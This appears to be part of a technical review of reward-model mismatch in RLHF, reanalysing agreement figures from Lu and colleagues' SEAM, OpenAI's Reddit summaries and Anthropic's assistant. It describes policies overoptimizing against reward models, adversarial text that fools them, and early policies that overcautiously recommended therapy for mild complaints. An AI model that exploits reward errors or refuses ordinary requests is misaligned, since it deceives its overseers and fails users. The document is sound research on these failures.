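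Lu and colleagues do not make clear which models they scaled up in this comparison. They describe it as a reanalysis of the data from the human test, but also as a change in the base model of both the policy and the reward model. They do not say whether the larger policies wrote new answers or whether annotators judged any of them.

If the larger reward models scored answers from larger policies, the policy and the reward model improved together, and their effects on agreement could cancel out. Better policies may write pairs of answers that are harder to tell apart, so a better reward model might still reach only 60% agreement. This effect was probably small, since GPT-4's rating of the policies rose by only 0.11 points from the smallest size to the largest. If the larger reward models instead rescored the original answers, the comparison would isolate the effect of reward model size.

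The agreement counts are weak evidence that all three reward models scored the same pairs, rather than a separate set for each size. Out of 1,000 pairs at each size, the models agreed with people on 605, 607 and 604. With separate sets, counts this close would occur less than 2% of the time, even if all three models were equally accurate. If they all judged the same pairs, and any two of them differed on a tenth of those pairs, the chance would be about 7%.

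The sample is too small to show that reward model size makes no difference. The 70B reward model was 1.5 points more accurate than the 7B one on held-out pairs. If that advantage had carried over in full to the policies' answers, the 70B model's agreement rate would have been 62.0%, which is 1.6 points above the observed 60.4%. The margin of error on the difference between the two models is about 4.3 points if each had its own pairs, and about 2 points if they shared the pairs and differed on a tenth of them. Both margins are larger than the 1.6-point gap, so the results are consistent with the advantage carrying over completely or disappearing. Detecting a 1.5-point difference 80% of the time would take nearly 17,000 pairs per size with separate samples, or about 3,500 shared pairs.

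The results make a large benefit from model size unlikely. Even with separate samples, the 70B model's advantage on the policies' answers is probably no more than about four points, which would be a small improvement for ten times the parameters.

But size also had little effect on held-out pairs, where the answers came from the same source as the training data. Because a larger reward model had hardly any benefit even there, the experiment is a poor test of whether such benefits persist when the responses change. The votes may be so noisy that no model could get far above 68%.

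The annotators' choices may also be noisy. Lu and colleagues do not report how often annotators agree with each other, so the highest agreement a reward model could reach is unknown. If two annotators would agree on only 60% of these pairs, a larger model could have almost no room to improve.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a cleaner design, changing only the reward model and keeping the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters. Among reward models that gave a verdict without written reasoning, larger ones led to better policies, as rated by a reference judge. The pattern was less regular among reward models that reasoned first.

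### SEAM, an estimate without human labels

If questions on which the reward model is wrong add noise to training, leaving them out should help. Lu and colleagues first used the human labels to remove the questions on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, then ran PPO again and got a significantly better policy. The improvement may have a different explanation from theirs, because many disagreements arise by chance between answers of similar quality, so removing them also removes many questions on which neither answer is better.

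Labeling a whole training set by hand would be expensive, so they devised an automatic estimate called SEAM, after "seamlessness", their word for how well a policy and a reward model fit together. For each question $x$, SEAM needs a good reference answer $y^*$ and a set of worse answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. In its basic form it is

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid x)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \max\{r(x, y_i) - r(x, y^*),\ 0\}$$

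The error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero if the reward model scores the reference answer at least as high as the worse one. Otherwise, it is the number of points by which the worse answer outscores the reference. If the reference answer scores 2.0 and two worse answers score 1.5 and 2.4, the errors are 0 and 0.4. $P(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy would write the worse answer. The sum is therefore large when the reward model scores worse answers far above the reference and the policy is likely to write them.

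Each additional word lowers an answer's probability, so long answers have tiny probabilities. Lu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. The result is negative, so in practice a low SEAM score indicates a bad question.

Taken literally, however, this change also reverses the effect of probability. Suppose the reward model makes a 1-point error on each of two answers, whose average log-probabilities are −2 and −9. The errors contribute −2 and −9 to the score, respectively. The error on the answer that the policy is less likely to produce now counts more than four times as much as the other, whereas in the basic formula it would count less.

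The method has three variants, each of which gets its 30 worse answers per question from a different source. SEAM-Contrast uses good answers to other, similar questions, which should be poor answers to the original question. SEAM-GPT has GPT-4 write answers with factual mistakes, irrelevant material or bad grammar. SEAM-Adv uses adversarial attacks, which alter the wording of an answer until the reward model scores it above the reference answer.

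The attacks reliably fool the reward model, but with text that a policy would almost never write. The average log-probability was between −9.2 and −9.9 for the attack answers, compared with −1.8 for GPT-4's and −3.1 for the borrowed ones. If length is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), a typical token had a probability of about 0.01% or less in the attack answers and 16% in GPT-4's.

To test SEAM, Lu and colleagues dropped the 20% of PPO questions with the lowest scores and trained again, using the five best policies and the five best reward models. The resulting policies improved, most with SEAM-GPT and least with SEAM-Adv. Dropping a random 20% made no significant difference, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the gain. SEAM-GPT also made the plateau less flat, with better starting models again bringing some improvement.

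The abstract reports a 4.5% gain from filtering. If this is relative to ratings of around 5.3, it is roughly a quarter of a point on GPT-4's ten-point scale. In a separate test of filter rates from 10% to 80%, performance peaked when about 40% of the questions were removed, although the paper uses 20%.

They also added training data for the lowest-scoring 20% of questions, creating five extra examples per question for the policy and five for the reward model. This worked better than doing the same for random questions and about as well as adding examples for every question.

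These tests show that SEAM can help choose training data, but not that it estimates mismatch with people. Lu and colleagues could have used their human labels for 1,000 questions to check whether low scores predict disagreement with the annotators, but they report no such check. In the most successful variant, GPT-4 also writes the bad answers used to decide which questions to drop and rates the resulting policies, so some of the gain could reflect what GPT-4 in particular treats as a bad answer.

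SEAM also may not measure the fit between two particular models. Lu and colleagues compared the worst 20% of questions for three combinations of policy and reward model, and any two of these sets shared between 64% and 72% of their questions. Unrelated sets would share about 20%. Most of the questions SEAM picks out therefore seem to be hard for all of these reward models. A developer can use the scores to rank questions but not to decide which are good enough, because the scale has no natural threshold. Lu and colleagues note this limit, and add that they did not test SEAM in a system that keeps updating both models from users' feedback.

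### Later work on the same problem

Nobody appears to have repeated the human test at the three sizes. Other researchers have since proposed different measures of mismatch and ways to reduce it.

*CHARM* (2025) uses public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Its "mismatch degree" compares how often a reward model prefers policy A to policy B, $\hat{P}$, with how often people would be expected to prefer A, $P$, given the two policies' ratings on the site:

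$$\text{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat{P} - P}{\max(P,\ 1 - P)}\right|$$

If people would prefer A 55% of the time and the reward model scores it higher 70% of the time, the mismatch degree is 0.15/0.55, or 0.27. Unlike SEAM, this measure compares the reward model directly with human judgment, but it detects only a bias towards one policy and misses errors that cancel out.

Most of the proposed remedies keep the reward model up to date without new human labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes as it processes a response, and retrain a small part of the reward model at every step. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same training method with an ordinary reward model.

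The training pairs for these updates are the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. If it ranks them in the wrong order, the update reinforces the mistake.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, alternate between training the policy and the reward model. After each round of policy training, they assume that the new policy's response to a question is better than the old policy's, and train the reward model on those pairs. They leave out pairs where the current reward model strongly prefers the old response. The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of a comparable method that didn't update the reward model.

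The assumption that newer is better is reasonable early in training but fails under overoptimization. The reward model would then learn to prefer the responses it had overrated.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, blame a "competence mismatch" between an improving policy and a fixed reward model. They train a single model to both answer and judge, so that the two abilities can improve together. To anchor its judgments, they mix in existing preference data, along with mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6% for the separate reward model it replaced. RewardBench consists of fixed pairs of other models' responses, so these scores don't measure how often the model agrees with people about its own.

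## Reddit summaries, 2020: agreement falls for people and reward models alike

The Stack Exchange experiment gives no figure for how often people agree with each other, so its 40% mismatch rate is hard to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measured how often labelers agreed with each other and with two reward models about summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models disagreed with labelers more often when the policy writing the summaries had been trained on human feedback, but the labelers seem to have disagreed with each other more often too.

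### Both summaries from one policy

Each summary had to convey a post in fewer than 48 tokens to someone who could not read the post. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its shorter account of the project. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. They then read the post and rated the pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. OpenAI trained the final reward models, which had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on about 65,000 of these comparisons.

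Even careful labelers often disagreed. One post came from a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, because her own mother had left when she was 14. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly described her as doubting whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one, so no reward model could have matched more than four of the seven. (Stiennon and colleagues picked this example for its difficulty.)

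Over 40% of the training comparisons paired a policy's summary with the one the post's author wrote. To remove the policies' quality as a factor, Stiennon and colleagues instead measured agreement on pairs of summaries sampled from the same policy at the same temperature.

| Policy that wrote the summaries | Two labelers | 1.3B reward model and a labeler | 6.7B reward model and a labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
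| 1.3B, supervised training only | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 65.8 ± 2.0% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |
| 6.7B, supervised training only | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 67.5 ± 1.1% | 69.7 ± 1.1% |
| 6.7B, trained on human feedback | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 57.4 ± 2.0% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |
| 6.7B, supervised, news articles | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 64.8 ± 1.4% | 66.5 ± 1.3% |

The figures after the ± are standard errors.

PPO training started from the 6.7B supervised policy, so we can compare agreement before and after. Agreement fell by 7.4 points for the 6.7B reward model and by 10.1 for the 1.3B one, both more than sampling error would explain. The summaries improved nevertheless. Labelers preferred the PPO policy's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length, compared with 43% for a larger policy that had only supervised training.

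Agreement between labelers fell by 10.4 points, but this figure is much less certain. For the trained policy, the standard error is 5.9 points, which corresponds to only about 70 pairs of labels and gives a 95% interval of 49% to 72%. The change could be anywhere from a 2-point rise to a 23-point fall, so the table alone does not establish that people agreed less often.

The researchers also compared summaries themselves. They agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs from the 1.3B supervised policy but on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, which came from a single trained policy. In a separate exercise, labelers gave a perfect score for overall quality to 45% of the trained policy's summaries and 20% of the supervised policy's, so close pairs had probably become more common.

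ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Its agreement with labelers also fell, from 57% to 50%. Nobody had trained the policy to raise its ROUGE score, so the pairs had probably become harder for any measure to rank.

### How low the mismatch could have been

The formula in the section on measurement uses the labelers' agreement with each other to set limits on the agreement ceiling. For pairs with several labels, Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often one labeler's choice matched the majority of the others. That rate can't exceed the ceiling, because the majority's choice is itself a predictor and the ceiling is the highest agreement any predictor can reach.

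| Policy | Agreement ceiling | Lowest possible mismatch | Mismatch, majority of other labelers | Mismatch, 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 68.6–80.5% | 19.5–31.4% | 25.6% | 29.2% |
| 6.7B, supervised | 70.8–82.2% | 17.8–29.2% | 26.9% | 30.3% |
| 6.7B, human feedback | 60.4–72.8% | 27.2–39.6% | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| 6.7B, supervised, news | 66.9–79.1% | 20.9–33.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |

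The reward model's mismatch rate of nearly 38% for the trained policy may be close to the lowest possible or about ten points above it. Uncertainty in the labelers' agreement rate widens this range. If two labelers would really agree on 72% of these pairs, a perfect reward model would have a mismatch rate of 17% to 28%, and at least ten points of the 38% would be the reward model's own errors. If they would agree on only 54.5%, one standard error below the measured rate, even a perfect reward model would have a mismatch rate of at least 35%, so the actual one would have almost no room to improve.

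The majority of other labelers did better than the 6.7B reward model on every policy, by three to eight points. This suggests some of the reward model's disagreement with labelers was avoidable. But the standard errors on the majority's figures run from 2 to nearly 8 points, so no single row is conclusive.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of harder pairs from that of worse judgment. Suppose training shrank the margin by which labelers prefer one summary to the other, by the same factor on every pair. The labelers' agreement above chance is proportional to the square of that margin. This agreement halved, from 20.8 points to 10.4, so the margin would have shrunk to 71% of its former size. A reward model's agreement above chance is proportional to the margin, provided the model still picks the majority's favorite as often as before. The 6.7B model's agreement rate would then have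 fallen from 69.7% to 63.9%, and the 1.3B model's from 67.5% to 62.4%.

The actual rates were 62.3% and 57.4%. On this estimate, harder pairs account for nearly six of the 7.4 points that the larger reward model lost, but only about half of what the smaller one lost. The estimate is at least as uncertain as the 60.4% it depends on. If labelers agreed as often as before, harder pairs account for none of the fall.

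The trained policy was also not a severe test of distribution shift. Its KL divergence from the supervised policy was 14, which is small compared with that of the overoptimized policies below. The reward models had also already been trained on nearly 8,700 same-policy pairs written by earlier PPO policies, about 13% of their training data. A reward model trained only on supervised policies' summaries might have done worse.

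### What a larger reward model gained

Stiennon and colleagues also trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling a model's size raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At these rates, gaining five points would take about seven times the parameters or 23 times the comparisons. Size mattered much more here than on Stack Exchange, where each doubling from 7 to 70 billion parameters added less than half a point.

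At 1.8 points per doubling in size, the 6.7B reward model should beat the 1.3B one by about 4.3 points. Its measured advantage was 5.0 points on the 1.3B supervised policy, 2.2 on the 6.7B supervised policy, 4.9 on the trained policy and 1.7 on news. The two reward models preferred the same summary in 71% to 79% of pairs, so we estimate margins of error of roughly 2 to 5 points on these differences. A true advantage of about three points on every policy would fit all four results.

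The larger reward model disagreed with people less than the smaller one, and it kept this advantage after the policy had changed. PPO had trained the policy to raise the 6.7B reward model's score, so if the policy had mainly been exploiting that model's errors, the 1.3B model might have agreed with people more than the 6.7B model did. It is less clear whether the larger model's agreement also falls less as the policy is trained. It fell 2.7 points less than the smaller model's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points.

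Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the project with openly available Pythia models and the same human comparisons. Their reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters agreed with labelers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs, averaged over four training runs. On news, the rates were 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6%. The validation pairs came from 241 combinations of policies, compared with 47 in the training data, so the larger models' advantage extended to many combinations absent from training. Going from 1 to 2.8 billion parameters raised agreement on the validation pairs by 4.1 points, but a similar proportional increase to 6.9 billion raised it by only 2.0.

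Accuracy varied widely around these averages from one batch of OpenAI's labels to another. The 1B reward model scored 50.8% on one batch, about the same as guessing, and 77.1% on another. The 6.9B model was more accurate than the 1B model on 14 of the 16 batches, and its advantage ranged from −2.6 to 14.5 points. A study that used only one batch could have found that size made a large difference or none.

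The 6.9B reward model's advantage over the 1B model was larger at the ends of the labelers' nine-point scale than around the midpoint. At the two ends, the 6.9B model agreed with labelers on 79.5% and 76.5% of pairs, 10.2 and 7.1 percentage points more than the 1B model. On either side of the midpoint, it agreed on only 58.9% and 58.1%, 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points more. Huang and colleagues treat the bottom of the scale as low confidence and are puzzled by the high accuracy there. But Stiennon and colleagues describe a scale on which labelers could be confident in either direction, so both ends probably mark clear choices.

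A larger reward model therefore improved agreement most where people had a clear preference. If a policy produces mostly close pairs after training, a larger reward model may improve agreement less.

### Length and other shortcuts

To find out what the reward models had learned, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers, who did not know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The reward models preferred it almost as often, the 6.7B model 82.8% of the time and the 1.3B model 79.4%.

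The reward models did much worse when an edit that improved a summary also made it shorter. The 6.7B model preferred these edits only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 66.0% for the 6.7B model and 76.2% for people, and adds 63.6% for the 1.3B model. By those figures, using five times the parameters closed only about a fifth of the gap between the 1.3B model and people. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7B model preferred it 89.2% of the time, about as often as people did.

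Labelers preferred longer summaries too, so a reward model's preference for length partly reflects theirs, but it may be stronger. On pairs of summaries from the trained policy, labelers chose the longer one 55.8% of the time, the 6.7B reward model 59.8% and the 1.3B model 62.0%.

Length also makes the news results less impressive. Neither reward model had trained on comparisons of news summaries, and the 6.7B model still agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as another labeler did. But simply picking the longer summary would have matched labelers 62.4% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the 1.3B reward model's result on news, where the appendix has 64.8%. The authors probably copied the figure for length by mistake.)

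The larger reward model relied less on some shortcuts and more on others. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the 6.7B model. Another test compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The larger model did worse on this test, preferring the single title 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller one.

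Later reward models have similar weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial language models as judges. These models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and across the five features they disagreed with the majority of three people in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was lowest for list formatting, at about 15% for the reward models, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

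Bharadwaj and colleagues built the pairs to expose these biases, so the 39.4% does not estimate how often mismatches occur on ordinary responses. Extra training on examples in which the exaggerated version loses reduced the mismatch rate to 32.5%. Their main results average over the reward models, so they do not show whether the 27B model was less biased than the 2B one.

### When optimization goes too far

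The agreement rates above come from a policy that stayed fairly close to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a range of policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, some with a weaker KL penalty that let them move much further. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked the summaries less and less while the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preference.

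One of the overoptimized summaries, of a post by a man who wondered if he was too old to start gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The same policy's summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, have nearly the same wording and end with similar pleas for help, though they still convey roughly what each post was about. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones, so a policy that typically scores well above that level has probably been overoptimized.

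The policy that wrote these samples had a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 for the policy in the agreement tables. The earlier reward model was poorly prepared to score these samples. Only about 2,600 of that model's 47,000 training comparisons included a summary from a PPO policy, and that policy had a KL divergence of 1.8.

If the reward model scores such a summary above a human-written one and people prefer the human-written one, the mismatch rate on those pairs will be over 50%, worse than chance. Stiennon and colleagues did not measure agreement on pairs from the same overoptimized policy, where both summaries would be bad. They also tested both final reward models with best-of-N sampling, using up to 2,048 summaries per post, and quality held up for longer than when they selected by ROUGE. But by their formula, choosing the best of 2,048 gives a KL divergence of only 6.6,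 so this was a much milder test.

None of this shows whether a larger reward model can withstand stronger optimization, which later experiments tested with a reference judge in place of people. Results from Huang and colleagues hint that it can. Two of their 1B policies reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and began writing words without spaces between them. GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. They describe no such collapse at 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, but they enlarged the policy and the reward model together, so the larger reward model may not be the reason.

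## Anthropic's assistant, 2022: accuracy on responses from successively better policies

In the Reddit experiment, reward models disagreed with labelers more often after the policy had improved. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in conversations with an AI assistant. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of held-out pairs from the company's initial model, 70% of pairs from best-of-N sampling and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Its training data included comparisons from all three sources, so the fall is not obviously due to unfamiliar responses.

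### Three sources of responses

Crowdworkers held text conversations with the assistant, which offered two responses at each turn. To collect helpfulness data, Anthropic told them to ask for help with any text-based task and choose the more helpful and honest response. In separate red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Agreement with people | Mismatch rate |
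|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% | 26% |
| Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% | 30% |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | none | 67% | 33% |

The initial model was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to respond as if its prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. A reward model trained on the first source picked the best-of-N responses. The policies in the last row changed roughly every week for about five weeks. The agreement rates probably refer only to helpfulness, since Bai and colleagues give them while discussing helpfulness data.

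If Anthropic held out 5% of each source for testing, as it did with the first two, the seven-point fall has a margin of error of a little over three points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but it could explain the three-point difference between the last two sources.

Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker marked the weakest preference, which removes close calls and usually raises agreement. The remaining pairs include some with both responses from the same policy and some with responses from different policies. Anthropic often had several policies in use at once in the last phase, so cross-policy pairs may have been more common then. Those pairs are usually easier to judge, so accuracy on same-policy pairs could have fallen by more than seven points.

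### Why better responses are harder to rank

All three accuracies were measured on held-out pairs from the same sources as the training data, so distribution shift can't explain much of the fall.

Bai and colleagues discuss other causes when they plot accuracy against score. They kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They suggest that telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, that the training data contain few very good responses to learn from, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

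Similar scores would lower accuracy even if the reward model scored the best responses as well as the rest. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and people prefer each response exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from those scores. The reward model would then agree with people on 73% of pairs drawn at random, but on only 65% of pairs in which both responses score above average. A downward slope in the plot is therefore not by itself evidence that the reward model scores better responses less well.

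Anthropic's reward models were well calibrated on held-out helpfulness data when they were trained on helpfulness alone. When they were also trained on red-teaming data, they were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with their choices a little more often than predicted. For a calibrated model, 74% accuracy corresponds to a typical score difference of 1.05 between two responses, and 67% to 0.71. The fall in accuracy could therefore be entirely due to the responses being closer in quality.

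The Reddit results suggest that a change of this size is plausible. The labelers' agreement with each other in that study implied that, after training, the margin by which people preferred one summary over another was 71% of its former size. The same shrinkage here would account for nearly all of the fall from 74% to 67%. But Bai and colleagues do not report how often two crowdworkers agreed about responses from each source, so we cannot check whether people also found the later pairs harder to judge.

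A later experiment suggests that close pairs do not always fully explain low accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) scored responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and used a language model as the reference judge. The rubric scores agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from Qwen3-8B, a further-trained version. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of excellent responses raised agreement to 49.2% on Qwen3-8B's pairs, but only to 68.9% on the base model's. The refined rubrics recovered some of the lost agreement, so the original rubrics must have caused part of the drop.

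### How noisy the labels were

Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, a rate the researchers describe as poor compared with similar projects. If researchers and crowdworkers were interchangeable, the highest rate at which any reward model could agree with their labels on these pairs would be between 63% and 75.5%.

Crowdworkers and researchers probably were not interchangeable. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking, for example, and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. If crowdworkers shared tastes that the researchers lacked, they would agree with each other more than 63% of the time, and the ceiling would be higher. The reward model was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set, so the pairs may also have been unusually hard.

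The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' choices. This may be because training averaged out some of the inconsistency in individual crowdworkers' choices.

Later attempts to predict the helpfulness labels have reached similar accuracy with different methods. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. From these features, a simple statistical model called logistic regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) tested six other reward models on the helpfulness data, and the best, with 13 billion parameters, reached 71.0%. It may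 therefore be hard to predict these labels with much more than 72% accuracy, though a few similar results do not prove that such a limit exists.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, also suspect that Anthropic's labels are noisier than those in some other public datasets. They found many more pairs of similar responses in Anthropic's data than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-generated labels.

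Noise matters more in the test labels than in the training labels. When *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's training data, reward model accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Randomly swapping 10% of the test labels instead would lower a reward model's measured accuracy from 72% to 67.6%.

### The gain from a larger reward model

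Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with each about four times as large as the one before. For helpfulness data from the first two sources, Bai and colleagues fitted accuracy with the formula

$$A \approx 72 + 0.7 \log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}} + 1.5 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy in percent, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They do not say which logarithm they mean, but elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. (The base-10 logarithm of 64 is 1.8.)

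With natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in reward model size adds 0.7 × 2.303, or 1.6 percentage points. Ten times as many comparisons add 3.5 points. Going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, a factor of 4,000, adds only 5.8 points. Each doubling in size adds about half a point, compared with 1.8 points on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Doubling the data adds 1.0 point, nearly the same as OpenAI's 1.1. By this formula, a reward model would need 4.4 times the parameters to gain as much as it does from twice the data.

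In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used half of the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's initial model to train reward models based on T5, a Google language model. Average accuracy was 66.7% with 220 million parameters, 68.5% with 770 million and 69.2% with 3 billion. As a rough check on Anthropic's formula, this rise of 2.5 points is a little more than the 1.8 points the formula predicts for the same increase in size. If the formula used base-10 logarithms, it would predict only 0.8 points.

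The formula also assumes that extra data help small and large reward models equally. But Shen and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter reward models gained less from doubling the data than those with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, on all four datasets they tested, including Anthropic's.

Anthropic's results were less regular when Bai and colleagues trained reward models on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. Accuracy changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted the trend. They suggest this may be related to the size of the policy that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's average of 1.8 points per doubling covers much the same range of sizes, so it may combine a jump with slower gains at other sizes.

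Accuracy also rises unevenly with size in Eisenstein and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries, but the largest rise comes at a different size. Accuracy was 65.8%, 69.3% and 71.4% for the three smaller models, then 79.5% for T5-XXL, which has about 11 billion parameters. T5-XXL was pretrained differently from the other three, so size may not explain the whole increase.

Size had a clearer benefit when one reward model had to learn from both Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and its red-teaming comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. When models trained on both, giving the red-teaming comparisons ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest.

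### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

Anthropic's reward models sometimes failed badly on responses unlike their training data. In one test example, a person asks how US presidential elections work. The writer of one answer admits not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other answer is a detailed explanation that contains mistakes. The reward models scored the mistaken explanation much higher. They were trained only on responses written by language models, but people wrote both of these answers.

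A policy in training might exploit similar weaknesses. Having crowdworkers judge it at every stage would be slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a second reward model. They split the comparisons from the first two sources in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one reward model's scores and used the other only to measure progress. If the policy learned to exploit errors that only the first reward model made, its score from the second should stop rising as fast as its score from the first.

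The average scores from the two reward models rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher on average than the other reward model did, which Bai and colleagues interpret as overoptimization.

Bai and colleagues repeated the test with policies of seven sizes. In one set of runs, every policy was trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size. The policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the second 52-billion-parameter reward model. They conclude that larger reward models are more robust.

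However, the design favors that conclusion. The reward model used as the judge was the same size as the large one used in training and had the same pretraining, so the two probably shared some errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would score higher on both. A small reward model would share fewer errors with the judge, so its failures would be easier to detect.

Bai and colleagues also found that larger test reward models gave bigger score differences between small and large policies. But a more accurate reward model, if calibrated, will generally give bigger differences anyway, so this does not show that larger reward models are harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the whole test inconclusive.

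Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of shared pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same held-out accuracy. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, reward models from a different pretraining run scored its choices significantly lower than reward models from the same run did. Splitting the human data in half, as Anthropic did, may therefore understate overoptimization.

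The difference did not disappear as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

### Predicted and actual preferences

For its final policies, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with snapshots of the policy from different stages of training and choose between the snapshots' responses. Judged by their choices, the policy improved considerably, but less than the reward model had predicted.

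Much of the discrepancy came from using different conversations for the prediction and the test. For the prediction, the reward model scored single responses that the policy had added to conversations written earlier with other models. In the crowdworkers' test, the competing snapshots wrote the assistant's side of the whole conversation. Bai and colleagues recalculated the prediction using the crowdworkers' conversations and found that the difference in conversations explained "a significant proportion" of the discrepancy, but they do not give a percentage.

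The prompts changed as well as the responses, so this shift does not isolate how much less accurately the reward model judged the new policy's writing. The discrepancy that remained would be a better estimate, because in that comparison the reward model and the crowdworkers judged the same pairs.

Bai and colleagues considered two explanations for the rest. The reward model may have misjudged some of the policy's responses, or score differences may not add up. For example, if A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, people may prefer A to C less often than a difference of 4 implies. To test the second explanation, they recalculated the results using only which response the reward model ranked higher in each pair. The results changed little, so misjudgment is the more likely explanation. However, the results compare overall win rates, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, so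 they do not give a mismatch rate.

### Fresh comparisons in place of old ones

Bai and colleagues attribute the reward model's weakness at high scores to a lack of training data in that range. The shortage was extreme in their red-teaming data because crowdworkers always chose the more harmful response, so the conversations rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Early policies learned to give exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, but their helpfulness scores could still rise.

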